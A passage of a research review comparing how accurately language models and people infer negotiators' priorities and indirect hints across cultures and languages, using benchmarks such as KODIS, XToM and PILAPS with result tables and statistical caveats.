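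Afterwards, participants rank the issues as most, middle or least important to themselves, to check that they remember their own priorities. Then they guess their partner's ranking. The distance between that guess and the partner's real points measures how well they understood their partner.

Hale and colleagues also calculate how much each pair could gain by trading, which they call *integrative potential*:

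$$IP = 1 - \frac{\sum_i b_i s_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2}}$$

Here $b_i$ and $s_i$ are the points that the buyer and the seller give to issue $i$. The result is 0 if the two divide their points identically and 1 if they care about entirely different issues. For the supplier and buyer above, it would be about 0.39. Researchers can use this measure to compare mixed and same-country pairs that had similar opportunities to trade, so that they don't blame poor listening when there was little to trade.

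Participants' culture is measured with 18 questions about dignity, face and honour. People in *dignity* cultures regard a person's worth as intrinsic, so an insult does little to it. In *honour* cultures, people must claim their worth and defend it. In *face* cultures, worth also depends on other people, but retaliating against an insult would damage it further. After the dispute, participants complete another questionnaire about tactics, which includes the statement "I shared my preferences with the other party." The answers would roughly separate direct speakers from indirect ones.

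### What KODIS could show about accuracy

KODIS suits stratified evaluation because each speaker supplies the ground truth about their own priorities. In the restaurant study by Lim and colleagues, researchers labelled the chats instead. KODIS also includes the partner's guess about those priorities, based on the same conversation a model would read. A partner from the speaker's country is roughly an in-group listener, while one from another country is an outsider. Researchers could compare a model's accuracy for each speaker with the accuracy of both kinds of partner.

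Nobody appears to have published a comparison of how well people read each other's priorities across cultures. Hale and colleagues analyse emotion rather than the guesses about priorities. *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (2025) and *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (2026) both compare people with language models playing the same roles, using a subset of 248 dialogues chosen because both participants had complete personality data. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) uses the scenario to test AI mediators but gives them each side's preferences.

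Anyone who runs the comparison will have to account for how people divide their points. Hale and Gratch report that KODIS buyers put an average of 57 points on the refund and between 13 and 16 on each of the other issues. A model could guess "refund first" for every buyer and often be right without reading the conversation. If buyers in one country cared less about refunds, the same model would be less accurate there for reasons unrelated to how people talk. The evaluation would need to report, for each group, how much reading the conversation improves accuracy over that default guess.

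Participants' stated priorities are also a less reliable ground truth than a list of points suggests. In Hale and Gratch's experiment, the preferences participants gave before and after the dispute had an average rank correlation of only 0.58, where 1 would mean an identical order. Some people may have changed their minds during the argument, and others may have answered carelessly. Either way, even a perfect reader of the conversation would not match the first set of answers every time. The participants were all in the United States and argued with a buyer they were not told was an AI, so the figure for KODIS may differ.

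The KODIS participants are also spread unevenly across countries. The counts in the paper work out to 1,315 same-country pairs, 341 mixed pairs and 749 people who argued with GPT-4 because no human partner was available in time. Americans make up about 56% of all participants. The 211 South Africans in human pairs are enough to measure an accuracy near 50% to within about 7 percentage points, but only 43 of them were in mixed pairs, where the margin would be about 15 points. Japan isn't among the countries the paper lists by name, so KODIS can't be used to retest the American-Japanese result.

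Country is also an imperfect stand-in for the traits of interest. Because everyone wrote in English, a low score for Mexican participants could reflect second-language English as easily as culture. The dignity, face and honour scores avoid relying on national labels, but Brett (also a co-author of the KODIS paper) and Crotty warned in 2007 that cultural values measured person by person do not predict behaviour very well. They argued that culture belongs to groups and makes no sense as a property of one individual. The scores might still help to describe groups, but classifying what each participant wrote would be a safer way to measure directness.

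### The transfer test

Hale and colleagues tested whether the link between emotions and satisfaction among Americans holds elsewhere. In June 2024, they had GPT-4o rate the emotions in every message, including anger, compassion and fear. They then fitted a regression on a random half of the American pairs to predict participants' satisfaction from those ratings, and tested it on the other half and on data from four other countries. They repeated this 1,000 times with different splits. The table shows $R^2$, the share of the variation in satisfaction that the regression explains, averaged over four kinds of satisfaction: with the outcome, the process, the relationship and oneself.

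| Country | Same-country pairs in KODIS | $R^2$, same-country pairs | $R^2$, mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 826 | 0.236 | 0.227 |
| United Kingdom | 148 | 0.188 | 0.215 |
| Canada | 135 | 0.211 | 0.214 |
| Mexico | 96 | 0.137 | 0.170 |
| South Africa | 84 | 0.047 | 0.157 |

Among same-country pairs, the regression, which used only the emotion in the messages, predicted satisfaction nearly as well for Canadians as for Americans, much less well for Mexicans, and hardly at all for South Africans. Satisfaction is different from priorities, since a buyer can be furious overall and still care more about the review than the refund. The result is a reason to suspect that inferences tuned on Americans transfer poorly, but it doesn't measure differences in how accurately priorities are inferred.

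Hale and colleagues offer two explanations and think both probably apply. GPT-4o may have misjudged the emotions, for example by overestimating anger in South African messages. Or it may have judged them correctly, but emotion may play a different part in South African disputes, so that the same level of anger goes with a different level of satisfaction. The first problem calls for more accurate emotion recognition, and the second for a different rule linking emotion to satisfaction.

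In mixed pairs, however, where the partner comes from another country, the figure for South Africans rises from 0.047 to 0.157. Perhaps people adapt to a foreign partner, as the Japanese managers did, but so few South Africans were in mixed pairs that the rise could also be partly chance.

Hale and colleagues recommend having people from the cultures concerned rate the emotions, to separate the two explanations. A related paper, *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* (Rakshit, Hale and colleagues, 2025), compared models with human raters on 100 KODIS messages, but all the raters were in the United States. Rakshit and colleagues also found little sign that gender and culture interact in the emotions GPT-4o recognised, and suggest that systematic misclassification would have produced such an interaction. This is weak evidence against misclassification, because a model that overestimated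 anger equally in South African men and women would produce no interaction.

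## Models tested on the same negotiations in five languages

The KODIS results don't separate the effects of language from those of culture, because participants from different countries differ in both. To isolate language, researchers can translate one set of negotiations into several languages and ask a model for each person's priorities in every version, so that only the language changes. Chan, Yim and colleagues (2025) did this in *XToM* with English, Chinese, German, French and Japanese. Their results are the most direct evidence so far that how accurately models infer stakes depends on the language people use.

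### Two campers and nine packages

The negotiations come from *CaSiNo* (Chawla, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021), a collection of 1,030 English negotiations in which 846 people in the United States played neighbours at a campsite. Each pair had three packages each of food, water and firewood to divide, on top of basic supplies. The researchers randomly assigned each person a high, medium and low priority among the three items, worth 5, 4 and 3 points per package, and points earned a small cash bonus. Participants then thought up reasons for their assigned priorities, such as needing more water for a hike.

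In the paper's sample negotiation, one camper was assigned food as the top priority, then firewood, then water. This camper began by asking for firewood, because the group liked bigger fires. When the neighbour wanted water, the camper replied that water was "a little important to us too", then offered all of it in exchange for all the food. The camper got two packages of food and three of firewood. The neighbour, whose top priority was water, got the rest.

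Exact match counts an answer as correct only if the whole priority order is right. Someone who took the camper's opening request at face value would answer firewood, food, water, which places water correctly but scores zero. (Unlike Kenji with "a little difficult", the camper meant "a little important" literally.) Three items have six possible orders, so a random guess is right about one time in six.

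*Opponent Modeling in Negotiation Dialogues by Related Data Adaptation* (2022) had software predict the other side's order of priorities after each of their remarks, because a negotiator needs the estimate before the conversation ends.

### An answer key that moves

*NegotiationToM* (Chan, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) turned 395 of the camping negotiations into a test for language models. "ToM" stands for *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what other people want, believe and intend. After each round, the model must name each camper's high, medium and low priority, choosing from food, water, firewood and "not given". It scores only if all three answers are right.

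The test's ground truth comes from graduate students rather than the random draw. They read each negotiation up to a given round and recorded the order that the conversation so far implied. The table follows one camper from the paper's worked example.

| Round | What the camper does | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks what the neighbour needs most | not given | not given | not given |
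| 2 | Asks again | not given | not given | not given |
| 3 | Claims to need food and not care much for water; asks for 3 firewood, 2 food, 1 water | food | firewood | water |
| 4 | Offers to settle for 3 firewood, 1 food, 1 water | firewood | food | water |

A model that kept its round 3 answer in round 4 would score zero. But the camper's assigned priorities did not change between those rounds, so at least one of the two answer keys contradicts them. As in the study of friends choosing a restaurant, a score on this test therefore measures agreement with careful readers. Those readers agreed with one another fairly well, at 0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

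Three other graduate students matched the answer key 91% of the time. The best model, the June 2023 version of GPT-4, matched it 63% of the time. Models often named an item before the campers had revealed enough to justify it, a mistake that a confidence level should prevent.

GPT-4's score also depended heavily on how the question was asked. It scored 63% when it was asked for all three priorities in one prompt, 40% when it was asked for them in three separate prompts, and 20% when it was asked for a ranking. Translating a test changes the wording of the questions as well as the conversation, so the questions may account for part of any difference between languages.

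### How XToM translated the dialogues

*XToM* uses 300 dialogues from *NegotiationToM*. GPT-4o, which had scored slightly better overall than the translation service DeepL on automatic measures, drafted the translations. Three native speakers of each language, all with certified proficiency in English, then corrected the drafts and rated the results.

The ratings follow a standard scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics. Raters count errors in areas such as meaning, grammar and style, weight them by type and severity, and divide the total penalty by the number of words. A text with 5 penalty points per 100 words scores 95. XToM used 95 as its pass mark instead of the usual 90. The corrected negotiations averaged between 99.0 and 99.99.

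The same twelve people corrected and rated the translations, so these scores are not an independent check. Still, bad translation is unlikely to explain the results below, because the Japanese version was rated highest and the French version lowest, yet the models mostly did better in French.

The Chinese questions call the firewood *huǒchái*, an odd choice because the word normally means matches. A negotiation in which campers argue over matches for a bigger fire still makes some sense, but the Chinese results deserve extra caution.

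### Accuracy in each language

The table gives the percentage of exact matches on the campers' priority orders, which XToM calls "desire". The GPT-4o version dates from November 2024, Llama 3.3 from December 2024, DeepSeek R1 from January 2025 and Qwen3 from April 2025.

| Model | English | Chinese | German | French | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.5 | 57.8 | 63.7 | 62.5 | 55.2 |
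| GPT-4o | 55.8 | 42.6 | 53.5 | 53.3 | 51.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.8 | 48.7 | 56.3 | 48.5 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3 235B | 54.2 | 47.2 | 51.5 | 35.3 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3 235B, told to think step by step | 66.7 | 58.8 | 64.2 | 56.8 | 56.5 |

All four models did worse in Chinese and Japanese than in English, even DeepSeek and Qwen3, which come from Chinese companies. Llama did best in German, GPT-4o had far more trouble with Chinese than with Japanese, and Qwen3 did worst in French. Telling Qwen3 to think step by step narrowed its gap between English and French from 19 points to 10, but widened its gap between English and Japanese from 7 points to 10.

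The weakest models had no consistent English advantage. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the ten models in the study, scored between 17.5% and 22.1% in every language. It did so poorly even in English that there was little room for a gap.

### Could the gap be chance?

XToM has about 586 of these judgements per language. For DeepSeek R1 in English and Japanese, the standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of a chance difference, is

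$$\sqrt{\frac{0.665 \times 0.335}{586} + \frac{0.552 \times 0.448}{586}} \approx 0.028$$

or 2.8 percentage points. The observed gap of 11.3 points is four times that. If the judgements were independent and the model equally good in both languages, a gap this large would turn up about once in 16,000 comparisons.

The judgements aren't independent, though, because each dialogue supplies two, one per camper, and a confusing dialogue probably makes both more likely to be wrong. In the worst case the two are always right or wrong together, which leaves about 293 independent judgements per language and shrinks the gap to 2.8 standard errors. That is less convincing when a reader could pick from so many pairs of models and languages. But both languages use the same dialogues, so a hard dialogue tends to lower both scores, and the difference between them should vary less than the formula assumes.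 Working out which effect is larger would require the individual answers, not just the percentages.

By the same simple formula, DeepSeek R1's lead in English over German and French is only 1.0 and 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance. GPT-4o's lead in English is 4.6 standard errors over Chinese but 1.5 over Japanese. Llama did better in German than in English by 1.2 standard errors. I would not read much into any single cell of the table, but the overall pattern for Chinese and Japanese looks real. The models inferred priorities 4 to 13 points less accurately in those languages than in English. German and French made little difference, except that Qwen3 was less accurate in French.

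Some of the gap between English and the other languages may come from the language of the questions. XToM tested this with short stories in which the model has to say where a character thinks an object is. When the story stayed in Japanese but the instructions were in English, Llama 3.3's accuracy rose from 69% to 81%, compared with 97% when everything was in English. In Chinese it rose from 69% to 77%. GPT-4o hardly benefited, and in Japanese its accuracy fell from 90% to 86%. So the language of the instructions accounted for a good part of Llama's gap on these stories. Nobody has run the same check on the negotiations, so it is unclear how much of the gap there comes from difficulty understanding the campers.

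XToM also has no human scores in the other four languages. The 91% human score from *NegotiationToM* is for English readers of English dialogues. Without scores from speakers of those four languages, it is unclear whether the models missed information in the dialogues or translation obscured some of the campers' priorities.

### Understanding the words is not enough

Another part of XToM suggests that the gap isn't simply due to models understanding Japanese and Chinese less well. It uses group conversations in which some people miss part of what the others say. Models answer fact questions about what was said and belief questions about what a particular person thinks, which depends on what that person heard. The table gives accuracy in percent.

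| Model and question type | English | Chinese | German | French | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, facts | 89.7 | 89.7 | 90.3 | 87.7 | 91.7 |
| GPT-4o, beliefs | 54.1 | 48.4 | 46.9 | 56.9 | 59.4 |
| DeepSeek R1, facts | 93.3 | 96.0 | 95.7 | 96.0 | 97.3 |
| DeepSeek R1, beliefs | 75.5 | 84.3 | 83.0 | 82.1 | 82.7 |

Both models answered fact questions well in every language, and best in Japanese. Their accuracy on belief questions was lower and varied more. DeepSeek R1 was 11 points less accurate on campers' priorities in Japanese than in English, and a developer who checked only whether it could follow a Japanese conversation would miss this.

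The order of the languages also changes with the task. English was DeepSeek R1's worst language for inferring beliefs and its best for inferring priorities. GPT-4o did best on beliefs in Japanese. These results therefore don't support a general rule that models reason best about people in English, and a belief test can't replace a test of priorities. Inferring stakes sometimes requires tracking beliefs about who heard what, for example when a participant joins a meeting late, but those beliefs are not themselves stakes.

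### Training on one language helps in others

Chan, Yim and colleagues also fine-tuned (further trained) some small models on the translated negotiations, the short stories or both, then tested the models on the belief questions from the group conversations. Training on both generally worked best. It raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy in Chinese from 31% to 52%.

In another experiment, they trained separate copies of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on each language, using the same number of examples. Training in one language usually improved accuracy in the others, and it sometimes even beat training in the tested language. Training in French gave the highest English scores, and training in English gave the highest Japanese scores. Mixing all five languages beat single-language training for Llama in English and Japanese, and for Mistral in Chinese and French.

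The small models seem to have lacked practice at the task itself. If their main problem had been weak Japanese, practice in English should not have helped so much. The larger models may be different. The experiments measured beliefs, so they don't show whether training would narrow the gap in priorities.

Training improves accuracy on priorities in English. *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (2026) compared two models on the original camping negotiations. One had 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and received each complete dialogue with a prompt explaining how to reason. The other had 8 billion parameters and had been trained on partial dialogues, and it was much more accurate. An organisation that wants to infer priorities accurately in Japanese might therefore benefit more from training a model on a few hundred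 labelled Japanese negotiations than from using a larger model, though nobody has tested this.

### Americans speaking Japanese

The Japanese version is a translation of negotiations between Americans playing campers. Chawla and colleagues recruited only in the United States, and they first showed every participant a training video that recommended starting with high offers, discussing preferences and explaining individual needs. This probably made the campers more open about their priorities than most people are, and certainly more open than the Japanese managers who let each other infer priorities from a series of proposals. XToM's translators corrected unidiomatic phrases, but they had no reason to turn a plain request into a hint.

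The test therefore measures the effect of language but not of communication style. Its gap could understate the problem for real Japanese negotiators, whose priorities may be harder to infer. It could also overstate the problem if blunt American bargaining in Japanese looks strange to a model that learned from text by Japanese writers. The paper suggests that cultural references lose some of their force in translation, but it gives only one example, a group conversation about festivals.

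The negotiations use the standard form of each language, which leaves out dialects and second-language speakers. Each negotiation has only two parties and three items. In a meeting of six people, a model would also have to keep track of who wants what.

The other large uncertainty is whether the results still hold, because XToM tested models from 2025 or earlier and no rerun on 2026 models seems to exist. *CogToM* (2026), a newer, related study, tested theory of mind broadly in English and Chinese. It found that most models had almost the same average score in both languages, with a slight advantage in Chinese. This gives some reason to doubt that the Chinese gap is universal, but CogToM doesn't cover negotiated priorities, and the order of languages in XToM changed considerably from one task to another.

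*Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with XToM, tested newer models on nine theory-of-mind benchmarks. All nine were in English, and *NegotiationToM* was not among them. GPT-5.6 Luna, from 2026, averaged 70.9%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, averaged 71.6%, so a later release date does not guarantee a higher score on such tests. The models had to pick from a list of answers, and the strongest models of late 2026 were not tested, so the results are weak evidence of what the best systems can do. Researchers will have to measure the language gap again to know whether it has closed.

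### Combining words with offers

Offers may be easier to interpret across languages than remarks are, since "three firewood, one food" means the same in Japanese as in English. The update rule of Konishi and colleagues, from April 2026, weighs each hypothesis about a party's priorities against both their words and their latest offer. For the offer, it assumes that a negotiator aims for a certain value in each round and gradually accepts less:

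$$P(d_t \mid h) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\big(\hat{U}(d_t; h) - u'(t)\big)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $\hat{U}(d_t; h)$ is the value of offer $d_t$ to the party if hypothesis $h$ is true, $u'(t)$ is the value the party is presumably aiming for in round $t$, and $\sigma$ sets how far an offer can plausibly fall from that target.

For example, the camper who offered to settle for three firewood, one food and one water would get 20 points if food is their first priority and firewood their second, or 22 if firewood comes first and food second. If the target is 24 points and $\sigma$ is 2 (both invented figures), and the two orders start out equally likely, the offer raises the probability that firewood comes first from 50% to 82%. The camper's earlier claim to need food lowers this to 78%, because a signal that food is important has probability 5/12 if food comes first and 4/12 if firewood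 does. The human annotators also moved firewood to first place in round 4.

In the simulated dispute over a sports facility, six parties negotiated over five issues for up to 24 rounds, and only 3 of the 720 possible deals were acceptable to everyone. Adding words to offers reduced the average error in estimating the other parties' scores from 189 to 159, but the error for the mayor rose from 112 to 159.

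Better estimates also seem to have helped the parties agree. The table shows how often all six agreed in 500 runs, depending on how they estimated one another's preferences.

| Method used by all six parties | Unanimous agreement |
|---|---|
| Words and offers | 62% |
| Offers only | 56% |
| No explicit estimate | 37% |
| Language model guesses the scores directly | 32% |

GPT-4.1 played all six parties, so the experiment did not vary the kind of speaker. *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation*, which tracks beliefs about priorities turn by turn, uses the American camping dialogues.

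An indirect speaker's words and offers could give the method conflicting evidence. For example, a negotiator might call the delivery date "a small concern" while giving way on everything else to protect it. The update rule treats words and offers as independent once the priorities are known, so every further understatement would count as fresh evidence that the date doesn't matter. The offer term also assumes a particular pattern of concessions, which a negotiator who makes few early offers may not follow.

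Konishi and colleagues suggest adding a reliability parameter that would give words less influence when they conflict with a party's offers. They propose it as a defence against insincere remarks, but it might also keep polite speakers from being misread. To find out whether the parameter is needed, researchers could run the offers-only version and the combined version on the same negotiations and compare the results separately for direct and indirect speakers. If words improve the estimates for direct speakers but worsen them for indirect ones, the method is misreading how indirect speakers talk.

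## Models tested on indirect speech

The campers mostly said outright what they wanted, so their negotiations are a poor test of how well models understand hints. Researchers usually test this separately, with multiple-choice questions about single remarks. These questions don't test stake inference itself. The best models of 2026 do very well on them, while smaller and older models often choose the literal reading.

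### How the questions work

Each question describes a situation, quotes an indirect remark and offers several interpretations. One is what the speaker meant, another is usually the literal meaning, and the rest are wrong in other ways. *PILAPS* (Cao, Korhonen and Liu, 2026) includes an item in which some boys are playing and Dan accidentally trips Scott, who gets very angry. Dan says, "Everybody's being wild." The options are that it was not Dan's fault (correct), that all the boys were careless (literal), that Dan likes living in the city, and that Dan likes living in the wilderness.

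These questions are quick to score, and the labels on the wrong options show what kind of mistake a model made. But the format makes the task easier. Anyone who rules out the city and the wilderness has a 50% chance of guessing right. The list also contains the correct answer, which a model might not have produced by itself. *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* (2025) cites earlier work in which most models could pick the right interpretation from a list but could not produce it. Some newer tests, such as *VakyArth* (2026), therefore add tasks without options, such as translating the remark into English.

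### Written scenarios and sitcom dialogue

Cao and colleagues assembled 1,886 items, half in English and half in Mandarin Chinese. In each language, 165 are short scenarios written for testing, and 718 are brief exchanges in which the model decides whether an indirect reply means yes or no. The other 60 come from a sitcom: *The Big Bang Theory* in English and *My Own Swordsman* in Chinese. In one of these, Mark tells Tom he is ready to go home. Tom protests that he has only just arrived, and Mark replies, "Good, perfect timing." Mark means that Tom can drive him home now, while the literal answer option is that Mark is pleased about the coincidence.

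Of the eight models tested, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash date from 2026 and the rest from 2024 or 2025. Gemini did best, averaging 97.5% on the purpose-written items and 86.4% on the dialogue in English, and 94.7% and 89.7% in Chinese. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 78.3% on the purpose-written items to 46.6% on the dialogue in English, and from 65.7% to 34.4% in Chinese.

These averages cover different mixes of tasks, which could explain part of the fall. The table compares only the three tasks that appear both as written scenarios and as sitcom dialogue: humour, irony, and remarks that break one of Grice's maxims. Ten native speakers of each language answered the sitcom questions. Guessing would score about 23%.

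| Average accuracy (%) | English, written | English, sitcom | Chinese, written | Chinese, sitcom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 98.6 | 86.7 | 95.9 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.1 | 70.6 | 84.9 | 81.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 74.7 | 50.6 | 74.8 | 59.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67.9 | 40.6 | 54.2 | 22.8 |
| Native speakers | not tested | 76.7 | not tested | 82.5 |

All eight models did worse on the sitcom dialogue in both languages, and Llama 3.3 70B was no better than chance in Chinese. Gemini, however, outscored the native speakers in both languages.

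Gemini's lead over the native speakers needs some qualification. The native speakers were Cambridge students told to give their first, natural interpretation, so more careful readers might have scored higher. They did worst on the humour questions, which involve choosing the punchline that completes a joke and have little to do with working out what somebody wants. Without those questions, Gemini's lead shrinks from 10 points to 9 in English and from 7.5 points to 2 in Chinese. Cao and colleagues changed the characters' names to make the shows harder to recognise but otherwise kept the wording of the scripts, so a model trained on those scripts may have memorised some of the answers.

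Kenji's "a little difficult" is closest to the category Cao and colleagues call indirect speech, in which the speaker conveys a request or intention without stating it. This category has only 20 items per language, all written for the test, and was the easiest in that set. Gemini scored 96.7% in English and 100% in Chinese, and Llama 3.3 70B scored 95.0% and 83.3%. Even Llama 3.2 3B, a model small enough to run on a phone, scored 88.3% in English, but it scored only 36.7% in Chinese.

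Across all the tasks, the four models from Chinese companies averaged 3 points higher in Chinese than in English, while the other four averaged 10 points lower. But in the camping negotiations, the Chinese companies' models also did worse in Chinese. That may be because those negotiations were American conversations translated into Chinese, whereas Cao and colleagues adapted names and idioms or used Chinese originals. The two studies also tested different skills and mostly different models, so the difference may have other causes.

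### Too literal, or not literal enough

Literal readings made up 79% of the models' errors on the purpose-written English items and 66% on the Chinese ones. On the sitcom dialogue, the models' errors were more often literal than people's in all three tasks and both languages. The difference was largest for Chinese irony, where literal readings made up 76% of the models' errors and 15% of people's. But people made only about 20 errors on that task, so 15% is three answers. The models' figures also combine all eight models, and the weaker ones made most of the errors. Gemini gave only 18 wrong answers on the Chinese sitcom items, and literal readings were not the most common kind.

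When Cao and colleagues prompted the models to first consider what the speaker was thinking or intending, the share of errors that were literal readings fell from 79% to 73% in English and from 66% to 60% in Chinese on purpose-written items. Prompting the models to think step by step raised it slightly, to 80% and 67%. On sitcom dialogue, the first prompt lowered the share by 1 to 2 points and the second raised it by 2 to 4. The first prompt also raised average accuracy on that dialogue by 3 points in English and 6 in Chinese, though Gemini's overall score fell slightly in both languages. On the purpose-written items, non-literal mistakes seem to have become slightly more common with the first prompt, so some models probably replaced the literal reading with another wrong one.

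Models can also read too much into a remark. In *DRInQ*, Arai and Ren (2026) placed the same question in different situations and offered five interpretations of each. In one situation, an older sibling asks a younger one, who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but a model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." In a meeting, a model that made this mistake would record hostility or objections that weren't there.

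On 400 hard items, the best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 67%, GPT-5 scored 62%, and people averaged 88%. The way Arai and Ren selected items widened this gap. They chose some because models disagreed with people about them, and kept only items on which at least four of five annotators agreed. The result shows that models sometimes over-interpret, but not how often they would do so in ordinary conversation.

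### How indirect is the hint?

*Read the Room, Read the Image* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026) sorts indirect requests into three levels. Its test, READI, has 45 English and 57 Korean items, each with a picture of the scene, a remark and four options. The table gives the average accuracy of all eight models tested and the individual accuracy of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, both from late 2025.

| Level | Example | English, all (%) | Korean, all (%) | English, top two (%) | Korean, top two (%) |
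|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional request | "Can you open the window?" | 80 | 77 | 93 | 100 |
| Strong hint | "I wish we had some fresh air." | 85 | 58 | 100 | 86 |
| Mild hint | "The air feels stuffy." | 45 | 50 | 70 | 75 |

Kenji's remark is a strong hint because it mentions Sunday and the difficulty. If he had said only that his parents were visiting that weekend, it would have been a mild hint. Even the top two models had trouble with mild hints, though Gemini 3 scored 93% overall in English and 88% in Korean. The link between indirectness and accuracy was statistically significant in English but not in Korean. The exact percentages don't mean much because there were so few items at each level. It is also unclear whether anyone could have understood the mild hints from the information given, because there are no human scores for comparison.

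Kim and colleagues designed the remarks to be ambiguous without the picture. Yet when they paired each remark with a picture from another item, Gemini 3 still scored 80% in English and 81% in Korean, where guessing would score 25%. These scores were lower than with the correct pictures, which shows that Gemini used the pictures, but it could evidently work out most of the answers from the words and the answer options.

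Korean models had no clear advantage on Korean hints. Kim and colleagues conclude that Korean-specific commercial models stay more accurate as hints get vaguer, but they tested only one, HyperCLOVA. It scored 81% on strong hints and 76% on mild ones, almost the same as the top two models.

### Speaking to the boss

Brown and Levinson's theory predicts that people hint more when they speak to someone with power over them. Chun and colleagues give the example of a junior employee who tells a manager, "Sure, I'll handle the extra work this weekend." The employee may be willing, reluctant or resentful, and an assistant that draws up the weekend rota needs to determine which.

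Chun and colleagues label the power relation in each of the 300 scenarios in their test, CEI. The speaker and listener are equals in 217, the speaker has more power in 61, and the speaker has less in 22. They don't report the models' accuracy for each relation. An accuracy of 25% on 22 scenarios would have a margin of error of about 18 points, so the test can't show whether models understand subordinates less well than managers.

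Overall, seven models from 2024 and 2025 named the speaker's emotion correctly in 13% to 25% of scenarios, where guessing would score 12.5%. These scores make the models look worse at understanding hints than they probably are:

- Chun and colleagues compare them with 54% for people, but that is the share of scenarios in which exactly two of the three annotators agreed, not an accuracy. Individual annotators matched the official answer 61% of the time, and their own votes had helped to decide it.
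- Replies in the wrong format counted as errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which came last at 13%, gave such replies 37% of the time. It was right in about 21% of the rest.
- The emotion labels are finer than stake inference needs. For the weekend rota it matters that the employee is reluctant, not whether the reluctance is closer to sadness or to anger. In 94 scenarios the annotators chose three different emotions, but in 38 of those they agreed on whether the feeling was positive, negative or neutral.

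### Answers without words

People also refuse without speaking. For *Unveiling the Limits of Large Language Models in Inferring Pragmatic Meaning*, Eo and Lim (2026) wrote 50 situations with four possible replies each. In one, A asks whether B has time at the weekend to help A move house. B might answer "Oh, my legs hurt", or reply with silence (written as three dots), a facial expression (an emoji) or a gesture (described in brackets). The models then chose among five interpretations.

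Most models understood the spoken excuses nearly as well as people did but had much more trouble with the wordless replies. Accuracy fell from 96% to 73% for OpenAI's o3, from 94% to 54% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and from 82% to 46% for GPT-4o, but only from 99% to 91% for six students. The models averaged 67% on gestures, 51% on facial expressions and 45% on silence.

More than half of the errors that Eo and Lim analysed were vague descriptions such as "A is asking a question, and B is not responding to it." That description is true but useless to anyone who needs to know whether B will help. A record built from such descriptions would omit B's refusal but would not usually show it as agreement, since outright misinterpretations made up only about 11% to 23% of the errors.

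Worked examples in the prompt helped the larger models, especially o3, while step-by-step prompting lowered accuracy more often than it raised it. All the models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may do better. Real conversations are harder than this test in some ways. The prompt told the models to assume that both people were taking the conversation seriously, and the four models tested without that instruction all did worse. Many meeting transcripts also leave out silences and gestures, so no model can interpret them.

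### Have the best models closed the gap?

The best models of 2026 seem to interpret a hint about as well as native speakers do, at least in English and Chinese, when somebody points it out and lists its possible meanings. The strongest evidence is Gemini's sitcom scores, which may understate current ability because Cao and colleagues switched off or minimised the models' built-in reasoning. But Gemini did no better with either reasoning prompt, so more reasoning may not have helped it. None of this applies to the small models, which an organisation might prefer because they are cheap or can run on its own computers.

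It is harder to say whether tidy test items make models look better than they would be in conversation. The drop in scores from written scenarios to sitcom dialogue suggests that they do. But native speakers also got about a fifth of the sitcom questions wrong, and they did not take the written test, so Gemini's drop may only mean that the sitcom questions were harder. Some indirect remarks are hard for people and models alike. In *From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice* (2025), a set of Slovene tests, both had no difficulty with literal remarks but reached only 68% on deliberately unclear ones. Sitcoms are also probably easier to follow than meetings, because scriptwriters want the audience to get the joke.

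Tests in which an assistant has to act on a hint provide better evidence. In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) had one model rewrite requests to an email assistant as hints and another check that each hint still conveyed the same request. The study compares direct and indirect versions of the same request, unlike PILAPS, READI and CEI. The table shows how the hints affected OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra, a 2026 model.

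| Task | Success with the original request (%) | Change with a hint (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about emails | 92.8 | −3.2 |
| Completing WorkBench office tasks | 90.7 | −10.7 |
| Completing ToolTalk conversations | 52.7 | −22.4 |

Rewriting the requests in plain, direct language made no significant difference, so the indirectness probably caused the worse results. On ToolTalk, the assistant omitted more required actions but did not take significantly more wrong ones. A user who hints would therefore often get less done, without an obvious error to alert them.

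Chen and colleagues measured completed tasks rather than inferred preferences, and they used hints written by a model, which may differ from those people use. On ToolTalk, the assistant may also have understood some hints but hesitated to act on them. Still, performance fell slightly on questions and more on tasks, which suggests that a high score for understanding hints is a poor guide to how well an assistant serves people who hint.

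### From a hint to a stake

A multiple-choice question identifies the remark to interpret, but in an hour-long meeting, a model has to pick out a hint such as "a little difficult" from hundreds of literal remarks. It then has to connect the hint to the right person and issue, and revise its estimate of what the speaker wants if the speaker later concedes.

A model also has to judge how much the issue matters to the speaker. Suppose a colleague says that Saturday "would take some arranging" and that Sunday "isn't ideal". A model could get two multiple-choice questions right by recognising both as objections and still not know which day the colleague would rather avoid. A test of this would need answer options that express the same objection at different strengths, such as "would rather not", "could come if someone covered a shift" and "cannot come".

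Dan, Mark and the junior employee are fictional, so the correct answers about them are whatever a writer intended or most annotators thought. Testing stake inference would also require a different ground truth, provided by real speakers who have recorded their own priorities, as the participants in KODIS did.

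## Models tested on politeness rules specific to a culture

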